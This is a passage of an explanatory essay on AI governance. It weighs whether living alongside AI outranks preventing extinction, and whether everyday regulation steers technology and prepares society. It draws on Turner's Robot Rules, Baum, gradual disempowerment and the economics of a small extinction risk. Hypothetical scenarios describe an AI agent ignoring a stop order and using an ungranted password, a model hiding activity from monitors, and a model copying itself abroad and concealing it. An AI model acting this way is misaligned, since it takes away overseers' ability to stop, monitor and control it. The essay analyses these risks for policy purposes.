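# Whether Living Alongside AI Matters More than Preventing Extinction, and How Everyday Regulation Shapes Technology

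## The question and its terms

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to focus first on the damage AI systems do now or on the possibility that far more capable systems could one day kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. In *Robot Rules* (2019), a book about law, the London lawyer Jacob Turner aims instead to set out how humanity and AI can coexist. He tells readers on the third page not to expect a discussion of robots taking jobs or taking over the world.

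Turner calls the other matters important and notes that other people have already written a lot about them. His publisher, Palgrave Macmillan, was less careful. In its announcement of *Robot Rules* (2018), it granted that people may imagine AI destroying humanity, but called living alongside AI "the actual challenge". The publisher thus ranked living alongside AI above the other matters, whereas Turner only chose it as the subject of his book.

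The publisher packed three more assertions into the same page: that the answers to legal questions about AI will probably influence how the technology develops over the next 10 to 20 years, that the time to build institutions is now, and that media attention to the existential threat hides the changes that are really coming. People who argue about AI tend to run these together, but they are different claims:

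- The priority claim: how to live alongside AI matters more than preventing extinction by it.
- The steering claim: everyday regulation changes which technology gets built, as well as how people use it.
- The preparation claim: rules and institutions that people build for present harms make society better able to meet an existential threat.
- The distraction hypothesis: talk of extinction draws concern, money or lawmaking away from present harms.

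Judging the priority claim requires a view of what people owe to future generations and a guess at probabilities. The other three claims are about cause and effect, and evidence could in principle settle them.

### Accepting one claim and rejecting another

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, rejects the priority claim. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes him calling the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In the same sentence he adds that bias is happening now and needs urgent attention. So someone can rank extinction first and still take other harms seriously.

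Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) come close to the priority claim in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They want attention on who is accountable for AI systems rather than on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, but they also write that they take long-term risks seriously. People can also rank extinction by AI low without ranking coexistence first. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists five speakers who think that other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, outweigh extinction by AI.

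Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the danger of extinction is real but treats the distraction hypothesis as an open question. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society, attention to extinction leaves less for bias. But if alarm about extinction makes people care about AI's effects in general, bias may get more attention too.

Either the steering claim or the preparation claim could also be true without the other. A data protection law might push companies to build systems that collect less about their users, but leave the country no better able to stop a system that had escaped its operators. A new agency might train officials who would be useful in an emergency without changing any products.

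Critics of extinction warnings often make several complaints at once. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists five from the reaction to two public warnings of 2023, one of which was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, asking the world to treat extinction by AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The complaints were that the risk is speculative, that the warnings divert attention from harms already happening, that they are a manoeuvre against regulation, that they hold back AI's benefits, and that they feed hype. Only the complaint about diverted attention is the distraction hypothesis. Proof that executives had signed in bad faith, for example, would not show whether research on bias lost money because of the warnings. The strongest critics combine several of these complaints. *Humanity in the Age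 of AI* (2025) calls the extinction story an ideological distraction from a bubble in AI investment and from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour.

### Existential risk, present harms and everyday regulation

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or, even if people survive, permanently lose power over its own future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists, alongside extinction, AI systems that permanently disempower humanity and a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. Sætra and Danaher suggest the example of a runaway system that destroys humanity through its control of the water supply, including the chemicals in the water. They tentatively rate runaway AI as unlikely, with a very high impact if it happened.

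Most people picture such a catastrophe as a single sudden event. The philosopher Toby Ord includes this in the concept, writing that it must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, objects that smaller harms, usually treated as ethical issues, could accumulate until they cross a critical threshold. If so, some work on present harms is already work on existential risk, and the priority claim does not apply to that work because it belongs to both categories.

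Present harms are damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as bias, fraud, job loss and unsafe products. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman whom ChatGPT had coached to come off her epilepsy drugs.

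Everyday regulation is ordinary law that applies to AI: liability, product safety, data protection, consumer and employment law, licensing, and disclosure duties. Much of it predates AI. In a lawsuit that CBS News covered in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man*, OpenAI is accused of practising medicine without a licence. Other rules are new and can be awkward to draft. Turner describes how Nevada's legislature defined AI in its 2011 rules for self-driving cars as the use of computers to let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". He points out that this definition would cover headlights that switch themselves on at night. In 2013 the state dropped it and instead defined an autonomous vehicle by whether it can drive without a human's active control or monitoring.

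### Presentists and futurists

People were already arguing about whether to worry about current or future AI before ChatGPT was released. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) named the two sides "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term. Baum, who studies global catastrophes, warns that this is a generalisation and that some experts support both claims.

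Baum also tried to identify each side's starting point. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence, which is the field's oldest goal. Others argue from ethics that if every life counts equally, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now, then anything that could change the whole course of civilisation outweighs everything else, even if its probability is small. Presentists start with the AI systems that already exist. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that the hand-wringing over superintelligent machines was a distraction from the sexism and racism already entering ordinary algorithms. Baum finds it ironic that the equal worth of all people is both the reason to oppose racial bias and the reason some futurists give for passing over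 it.

Researchers now usually call the futurist side "AI safety" and the presentist side "AI ethics". In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how much the two sides collaborate. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Their statistical tests rule out chance as the explanation, but don't show hostility, since people in any two specialities mostly write with others in their own. The same data also fit badly with the idea of two opposed camps, because 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both sides.

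When Turner and Baum wrote, the best-known warnings came from philosophers, cosmologists and celebrities, but now they come from inside the leading AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Current employees publicly backed the warning (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*), and dozens of members of Congress called for action. About two weeks later, lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, but still favoured a select committee on AI, largely so that the lawmaker's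 own staff would not have to learn the subject.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

If Coxon is right, the "long-term" risk could arrive before 2030. Häggström had already argued in 2024 for dropping the word. He writes that the most respected forecast of 2020 gave a median of about three decades until the critical breakthrough, and that by the time of his essay many estimates had fallen to less than ten years.

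"Near-term" is no better a label, because racial bias in sentencing software will not go away on its own in five years, and machines can stay in use for decades. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, gives the example of the B-52H bomber, a 1960s aircraft that the United States plans to keep flying through the 2050s. Software installed in it today could still be choosing targets then.

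The two words also combine several things that need not go together, so people end up arguing past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, give an example from 2016, when the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity because experts did not expect it soon. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the worry to a wide public. But Bostrom's argument never relied on superintelligence coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two actually disagreed about how important it is to work on the problem now and whether anyone can make progress on it, which a survey about dates could not settle.

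Baum's remedy was to add a medium term between the near and long terms. He defines near-term AI as AI that exists or has a clear path to being built, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. He suggests that both factions have reason to care about the medium term. Turner's coexistence fits in the medium term better than in either camp, since he set aside both the usual near-term topics and the apocalypse. A University of Cambridge essay, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, argues for looking 5 to 15 years ahead. Its argument rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that nobody can tell early on what a technology will do to society, and by the time the effects are plain it is often too late to change them.

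The medium term can be defined as the period between today's AI and AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Defining it by danger is safer than defining it by dates, because the dates keep moving. Nobody knows how long the period is, and on Coxon's view it may be nearly over.

Prunkl and Whittlestone would rather take the two boxes apart. They split the distinction into four dimensions, each of them a sliding scale:

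- capabilities: is the concern with current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- impacts: does it look at effects on society now, or far into the future?
- certainty: how well do people understand the problem, and how much of it is speculation?
- extremity: does it cover harms of every size, or mainly the very large ones?

The case of the chatbot that coached a patient to stop taking her epilepsy drugs is at the near end of the capabilities scale, because the product is already in use. The patient has died and a court can hear evidence about why, so certainty is high by the standards of this debate. However, we cannot tell from a single lawsuit how many other users have followed similar advice. Extremity is low in the sense that the case concerns one death, not millions.

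Impacts are harder to place. The death is immediate, but court rulings on whether medical licensing law covers chatbots may shape machine advice for decades, and so may the habits that patients form in the meantime. That would be a long-lasting effect of present-day AI, which a simple choice between "near-term" and "long-term" leaves out. Prunkl and Whittlestone place their own research near this combination because they think others have neglected it.

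Now suppose that the faulty system runs a city's water supply instead of answering questions about pills, and that it is capable enough to resist being switched off. This case ranks higher on capabilities and extremity, and much lower on certainty. Somebody still has to decide who must test the system, who may stop it and who pays when it fails. People who accept the preparation claim expect the answers that courts and agencies work out for the chatbot to be of some use for the water system, while people who doubt it expect those answers to fail once the system stops following instructions.

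## The case that everyday regulation steers AI and prepares society

Turner's case for new rules does not depend on machines ever matching human intelligence. In a lecture recorded by the law faculty of Queen's University in Canada (Queen's Law, 2019), he said he was not very concerned with whether general AI would ever arrive. He thinks the legal problems already come up with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one or a few things well. His test is whether a system makes choices. *Robot Rules Review* (Dent-Spargo, 2019) quotes his definition of AI as the ability of something non-natural "to make choices by an evaluative process". This covers a system that has a goal and weighs up how to reach it, but not a program that follows fixed if-then instructions, because people can trace every outcome of such a program to a programmer's decision.

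### From unpredictable machines to new institutions

In *Why we need robot rules*, a short article for lawyers, Turner gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. One of its moves baffled observers and even its own programmers, but hours later it turned out to be the winning move. Courts would have a problem if a machine that can surprise its makers in this way ran someone over.

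In *Responsibility for AI*, a chapter of *Robot Rules*, Turner examines the branches of law that could apply to AI, from negligence to insurance, and finds difficulties with each. Liability for negligence depends in part on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. Courts may also find someone not liable if another person's free choice came between the original mistake and the injury, and Turner suggests that the choice of a sufficiently independent AI system could have the same effect. Product liability law mostly treats a product as fixed once it leaves the factory. The Law Gazette's review of the book gives the example of a bicycle, which will not redesign itself to go faster. But an AI system that keeps learning might change itself after it is sold.

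Criminal law has a further difficulty, because most serious crimes require intent. A group of Swiss artists gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper a weekly bitcoin budget and let it choose purchases from illegal online markets. Its purchases included ecstasy and spyware, and the artists displayed everything it bought until the police intervened. A prosecutor would have had an easy case against a person who made those choices, but the artists had not chosen the drugs, and the program had no state of mind that a court could examine.

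One possible solution, which Turner takes seriously, is to give AI systems legal personality, a bundle of rights and obligations that would let them own property, sue and be sued. Companies already have it, and Turner explains that granting it to a machine would not mean treating the machine as a human. An AI system with assets could compensate the people it harmed. He expects that a single small jurisdiction, perhaps Singapore or Malta, could prompt others to follow so as not to lose business.

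Legislators cannot work out what the rules should be from these puzzles alone, and Turner thinks governments should leave that question until later. He wants them first to design institutions that people trust and that understand the technology well enough to write workable rules. In the Queen's Law lecture he compared the history of genetically modified crops on two continents. American regulators, he said, educated the public early and consulted them through citizens' juries and panels, so the eventual rules had legitimacy and the crops spread. In Europe campaigners dominated the debate, and by the time he spoke only one modified crop, grown in Spain, had a licence. The comparison fits the claim that regulation steers technology, since the same technology became two very different industries. It is weaker evidence that consultation caused the difference, because mad cow disease had also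 damaged Europeans' trust in their food regulators in the 1990s.

Turner prefers legislation to company codes or court rulings as a way to make rules for AI. Governments would prepare it together with companies, academics and the public. Companies drew up ethical codes for AI before governments did, partly to head off regulation, and he finds many of the codes too general to mean much. He argues that test cases are a poor way to settle difficult ethical questions because judges can rule only on the disputes that happen to reach them, and that the resulting law may be haphazard and contradictory.

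The institutions Turner has in mind would work across industries, and he connects this with the gradual shift from narrow to general AI. A medical regulator can deal with a system that only reads X-rays. But a general system that both gives medical advice and trades shares falls under several regulators, and each may leave the difficult issues to another.

They would also work across borders. Turner told his Canadian audience that most countries still had no rules for AI, so they could agree on common ones before different national rules became barriers to trade. He pointed out that international law varies in how strictly it binds countries. They can choose to copy a model law into their own statutes, as many have done for commercial arbitration, or they can bind themselves by treaty. His favourite precedent is the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which the United States and the Soviet Union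 agreed at the height of the Cold War. The Law Gazette's reviewer, otherwise won over by the book, doubts this precedent. He or she thinks both powers had their own reasons to present space as a peaceful scientific endeavour, and says they continued covert research in breach of the treaty's principles.

The last step in the case is Turner's warning that unless people act now, it may become too late to shape AI's development. In his foreword to the book, Lord Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, complains that sensationalist press coverage does almost more to mask the coming changes than to prepare people for them. He thinks this is partly because newspapers have raised false alarms too often, and partly because the changes are so far-reaching that most people find them too hard to think about constructively.

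Neuberger offers this as an impression, without any study of readers. The publisher singled out stories about extinction when it adapted his sentence for its announcement; Neuberger did not. He welcomes almost any discussion of AI's effects because it encourages people to prepare. He credits Turner with the view that the biggest question is how humanity should live alongside AI, a stronger claim than Turner makes in his own opening pages. Neuberger adds that some experts believe human survival could depend on solving this sort of issue, in which case coexistence and survival are not rival subjects.

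### Why the timing matters

Turner's urgency is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The other half is that people know little about a technology's effects when it is new. For example, an early British royal commission on the motor car worried most about the dust cars raised from untarred roads. By the time people knew about the worse effects, jobs, cities and other technologies depended on cars, and change had become slow and expensive.

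Change gets harder because of path dependence, the tendency of early choices to narrow later ones. Organisations buy equipment that works with what they already have. Staff learn one way of doing things, and the people who profit from it defend it. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* gives the example of American nuclear weapon systems that, according to a 2016 report, still used 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s.

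Law can enter this process early. Suppose a country requires hospitals to keep a record of why their software ranked one patient ahead of another. Suppliers will then build record-keeping into their products and hire engineers who can do this. A rival whose system cannot produce these records will struggle to sell it, even if its rankings are slightly more accurate. Without the rule, hospitals might all buy the rival's system, and a legislature that wanted explanations ten years later would have to make them replace it. According to the steering claim, a modest rule like this changes what is profitable to build while the industry is still choosing between designs.

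But a legislature that acts early does so when it knows least about the technology. Putting institutions before rules, as Turner does, partly addresses this problem. A government can set up an agency before anyone understands the technology's effects and let the agency write rules as it learns. In a similar spirit, Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse.

### Institutions that outlast their first task

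The claim that everyday regulation prepares society also assumes that bodies set up for today's problems will still exist, and be better at their work, when larger problems arrive. Baum thinks it plausible that they will still exist, because institutions are so hard to change. For example, the United Nations Security Council has kept the same five permanent seats since 1945. He writes that one could make a case for adding Brazil or India, but Argentina and Pakistan might object, so nothing happens. An AI agency might last in the same way, and its staff would gain years of practice with smaller failures.

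This is part of what Baum calls the medium-term AI hypothesis, that some period before human-level AI matters to both presentists and futurists. The alternative is a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists. The hypothesis is more likely to hold if today's techniques and social problems persist until human-level AI arrives, and a very long wait would make that less likely. Baum reasoned from the values each side professes and did not ask any presentists or futurists for their opinion.

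*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* finds strong support in only one of the four areas it examines, governance institutions. Baum's main example was an international panel on AI that Canada and France had just proposed. Its founding documents covered privacy, work and human rights and gave no sign of interest in general AI. But Baum thought the panel could last, as the UN's climate panel has since 1988, and take up long-term issues if people who cared about them joined. Turner, discussing the same plan a year earlier, said nobody knew whether the panel would replace existing bodies or just repeat their work. It launched in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI and joined forces in 2024 with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but it has far less standing than the climate panel.

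Baum was less sure about the other areas. He doubted that governments would give up enough sovereignty to create a global regime strong enough to make AI projects cooperate, and he thought voluntary groups of developers were too new to judge. With companies, much depended on whether research towards general AI would make money along the way, which would give them a reason to fight regulation, as tobacco and oil companies had. The leading developers have since begun selling forerunners of the general AI they hope to build, so they now have that reason.

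Armed forces seemed likely to stay involved throughout, and Baum thinks they can argue for caution, since they dislike weapons that don't work as intended. But he cites a warning from Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research. The United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare in the 1920s and 1930s, then reversed its position immediately after the attack on Pearl Harbor. That should worry anyone who accepts the preparation claim, because governments may abandon a rule they supported for decades in peacetime just when it is needed.

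### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

How much everyday law can do about an existential catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe would come about. The usual picture is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as manipulation, weak computer security, surveillance and economic disruption worsen one another and wear down society's ability to recover. A shock that a more resilient society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. Turner uses the same image to describe how companies release AI in small steps that users hardly notice.

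*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could lead to catastrophe without a hostile machine or a final shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over more of this work, that dependence weakens. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do today. Competition makes it hard to hold back, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. As people lose economic power, they also lose the political influence they need to protect what remains. Eventually humans might have no way to regain control, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

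If the danger builds up like this, much of everyday law is already a form of prevention. Employment law, competition law and the right to have a person review an automated decision all affect how much control people keep. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. Restricting ownership would conflict with Turner's idea of legal personality, under which victims are compensated from the AI system's own assets. Everyday law could therefore speed up disempowerment as well as slow it.

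Everyday regulation can also miss gradual disempowerment, because most everyday law responds to complaints of harm, and gradual disempowerment need not involve any wrong that a court would recognise. When a bank replaces its loan officers with a system that makes better decisions, the customers gain, and a regulator who looks at that one bank will probably approve. The loss of control becomes visible only when someone considers thousands of such approvals together, and no regulator currently has that job. This is a better argument for Turner's cross-industry institutions than the one about overlapping regulators.

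Everyday law would be much less useful against a sudden AI takeover. Liability makes companies careful because they may have to pay for harm afterwards, but after an extinction no court would be left to make them pay. Even a smaller disaster could cost far more than the responsible company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would be too weak. Licensing, security and testing requirements apply before harm occurs, so they keep some of their value, provided that the tests can detect the danger. In 2026 a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that the common-sense response is to prevent the development of superintelligence outright. A ban would also be a law, but it seems unlikely that a country would reach one through gradual improvements to consumer protection.

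The decisive and accumulative hypotheses can both be true. A country whose power stations and hospitals run on badly secured software is already in a bad state, and would also be easier for a hostile AI system to take over. Ordinary duties to keep software secure are useful in either case.

### Following one reporting duty

California and the European Union already have laws that require reporting of serious AI incidents, but a hypothetical rule makes a simpler example. Under this rule, whoever runs an AI system must tell a national agency within 15 days if the system causes a death, a serious injury or major damage.

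A hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. An update makes the system underrate chest pain in women, and a patient dies in the waiting room. The hospital reports the death to the agency, which has received similar reports from two other hospitals. Any one of these reports might look like bad luck, but the agency's staff notice that all three hospitals installed the same update. They warn every other hospital that has it, and the supplier withdraws it. The duty to report works very well here, and it also leaves the agency with people who can read a system's logs and know which engineer to call at the supplier.

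A year later, an AI agent that manages a company's servers continues a task after its operator tells it to stop, using a password nobody gave it. The company notices, shuts the agent down and loses nothing. Anyone worried about losing control of AI would want to know about this, but the company has no duty to report it because nobody died and nothing broke. The legislature could extend the reporting duty to near misses. That should be easier than creating a reporting system from nothing, and there is now an agency that can request the change.

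Next, a developer discovers during its own tests that a new model hides some of its activity from the monitoring software. The model is not on the market, so a reporting duty that covers only systems in use does not apply. Even if the legislature has closed this gap as well and the agency gets its report, officials can only ask the developer to stop unless they also have the power to suspend work on the model. Fifteen days is also a long time if the developer is using the model to build the next one.

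Finally, a model copies itself onto computers in several countries and hides that it has done so. The reporting duty is almost no help here, because somebody has to notice an incident before they can report it. If an engineer does notice within the first few hours, the agency's experience and contacts might save time. But the agency has no authority over computers abroad and no record of a similar case.

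The duty would do no better against gradual disempowerment, because there the systems work as intended. Counting failures doesn't show an agency how much control people are handing to those systems. The agency would have to collect other figures, such as the share of loan, hiring or benefit decisions that a person still makes.

### Does AI need new law at all?

John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI argued in 2023 that a radically new technology does not automatically need a radically new kind of regulation. They cited a Chicago law dean's remark that there is no "law of the horse", even though horses have been important in human history. General legal principles could likewise cover much of what AI does, by holding the system's user, maker or seller responsible, depending on the situation. They feared that a special scheme would be overcomplicated and unprincipled,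 and thought this might happen with the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, because it tried to list high-risk uses in advance. They did not apply this argument to relations between countries, where they wanted something like the system for controlling nuclear arms.

Tasioulas and Shadbolt cite the legal scholar Simon Chesterman in support, though his own position is a little more cautious. Chesterman (2021) writes in *New Rules* that existing norms can deal with many, but not all, of the challenges of AI if lawyers interpret them suitably.

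Turner replies that AI is unlike earlier technologies because it makes choices. Dogs and employees also make choices, sometimes surprising ones, and the law often makes owners and employers pay for the results whether or not they could have foreseen them. Dent-Spargo found the book persuasive but thought it could have given more room to the case for adapting old law gradually. Turner accepts that courts could stretch strict liability and similar doctrines to cover AI, but he worries that the doctrines would stop making sense and that developers might keep useful systems off the market for fear of being sued.

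That fear supports the claim that everyday regulation steers AI. If developers withhold a product because of liability rules older than computers, existing law is already changing which technology reaches people, for better or worse. So everyday regulation could steer AI even if Tasioulas and Shadbolt are right that AI needs no special regime.

Turner has since helped explain how existing law applies to AI. Fountain Court Chambers (2026) announced in *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* that he and five others had written a statement on liability for AI under English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, published it to reduce uncertainty about who is liable for an AI system's decisions. English courts have followed the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptocurrency, and later legislation reflected them. The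 taskforce is a much smaller institution than the ones in *Robot Rules*, but its statement gives people guidance without their having to wait for a test case.

### Is step-by-step law too slow?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that governments begin with transparency laws, which would give them the evidence to write binding rules later. Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* that this plan did not fit Amodei's forecast of powerful AI within one or two years. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Hashim asked why anyone would expect stricter rules to take less than one year.

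The pace of research may make this worse. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that rate holds, models will improve as much on such tasks during three years of lawmaking as they would have in six years at the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

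The month before, by contrast, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. A legislature would be unwise to base its plans on the report of no significant speed-up.

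Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, doubts that faster drafting would solve the problem. In Hear This Idea's *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, she says that nobody knows which AI laws to pass or how to write them, and that new ones would be out of date immediately. Private companies build most of the technology, so lawmakers are also poorly informed about it. She proposes a regulatory market, in which governments set the results they want and license private regulators to compete at achieving them.

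People who accept the preparation claim can answer that slow legislation is a reason to have an agency ready. A legislature may need three years to pass a law, whereas an agency with the right powers can change a technical standard in weeks. This answer is partly right, but setting up the agency also takes years. Turner published his plan in 2018, and most of the international institutions he wanted still do not exist. If AI could threaten humanity's survival before 2030, preparation will have to come mainly from existing bodies, with new powers where they need them. These delays weaken the steering claim less, because current laws already influence products.

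### False comfort and locked-in mistakes

Bad early rules can also do damage. Amodei wanted to start with transparency because overly prescriptive laws can become "safety theater", and Transformer agrees that laws are hard to undo. A weak rule is dangerous when people take compliance as proof of safety. For example, under the hypothetical reporting duty, the developer whose model hid from its monitors could truthfully say that it had reported every incident the law required.

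Turner gives an example of how a mistake lasts. The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, requires companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the Queen's Law lecture, he traced this wording almost word for word to a 1995 directive. The requirement makes sense for a program that follows a list of if-then rules, but a neural network reaches its decisions through a huge number of numerical weights, which nobody can write out as a chain of reasons. Canada's draft directive on automated decisions by government also asked for a "meaningful explanation", though Turner thinks this version is better because it drops the word "logic" and asks how and why the decision was made.

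Governments can guard against this by following Collingridge's advice to make rules easy to reverse, for example by giving a law an expiry date or putting technical details in guidance that an agency can rewrite. This helps more with bad rules than with bad institutions, because the durability that Baum sees as a strength of institutions also preserves their faults, as it has with the Security Council's membership. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may also come to like it because it keeps smaller rivals out. An agency that can rewrite its own rules will correct mistakes faster than a legislature would, but each time it will hear from the companies it regulates, which will usually know more about the technology than its staff do.

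## How much weight a small chance of extinction deserves

Two people can agree on the probability that AI will cause human extinction and still disagree about whether preventing it should come first. Suppose both accept 1% over the next ten or twenty years, setting aside whether that figure is accurate. One may think a 99% chance of survival is high enough to deal with fraud, bias and unsafe products first. The other may think preventing extinction should come first, because nobody would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

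### "Big bang, low bar"

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called warnings about existential risk fearmongering and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Price and Connelly (2023) replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) turned the reply into a general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher, proposed his title as a slogan that would come to mind as easily as "correlation is not causation".

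The rule follows from how bad each kind of mistake would be. An emergency room treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack is far worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Missing a real threat of extinction would be the worst mistake of all, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it. He takes no position on how likely extinction is, but he objects that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss leading AI scientists with the confidence the stakes require.

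His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the booster rockets, had warned managers about the seals six months earlier. When freezing weather was forecast for the launch, they spent hours arguing for a delay. Their managers agreed at first, then gave way when NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

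Price thinks commercial aviation is a better standard for a technology that could kill everyone. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. It is cruder than it looks, because the airline figure is a risk per flight and it isn't clear whether the AI equivalent of a flight is a single model, a year of development, or the whole enterprise.

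The Challenger engineers' request would also have done little harm if they had been wrong, because NASA would only have lost some time waiting for warmer weather. How much harm a false alarm about AI could do depends on how people respond. Extra research and monitoring would do little, but stopping AI altogether might mean giving up cures for diseases. Price's rule is a good answer to the headline in *Nature* because it shows that people should keep talking about extinction. It doesn't show that extinction should come first, and Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk.

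*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning, objects instead that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It argues that if the signatories thought current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This was a fair challenge in May 2023. It has less force against people like Coxon, who quit Anthropic and warned of extinction by the end of the decade. A distant danger can also be urgent if preventing it would take as long as the danger takes to arrive.

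### The price of a 1% risk

Price's rule doesn't tell a government how much to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work this out with the methods that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. He starts from the value of a statistical life, about $10 million. Economists derive this figure from what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one. It is not a judgement of what a person is worth. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one expected life.

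At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. The money would protect all of a person's remaining years, perhaps forty, so Jones spreads the payment over time. If the danger comes once in the next two decades, he gets about 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year as the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk.

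Jones compares this with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. He doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) points out another difference. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, but a country that pays to make AI safer protects the whole world and gets only a share of the benefit.

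In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. They stop adding to safety when another dollar of consumption would be worth more to them than the extra chance of staying alive. The ratio of safety spending to consumption then equals three numbers multiplied together:

- the percentage fall in risk when safety spending rises by 1%
- the risk itself
- the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption.

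Cautious guesses of 0.01, 1% and 180 give a ratio of 1.8%.

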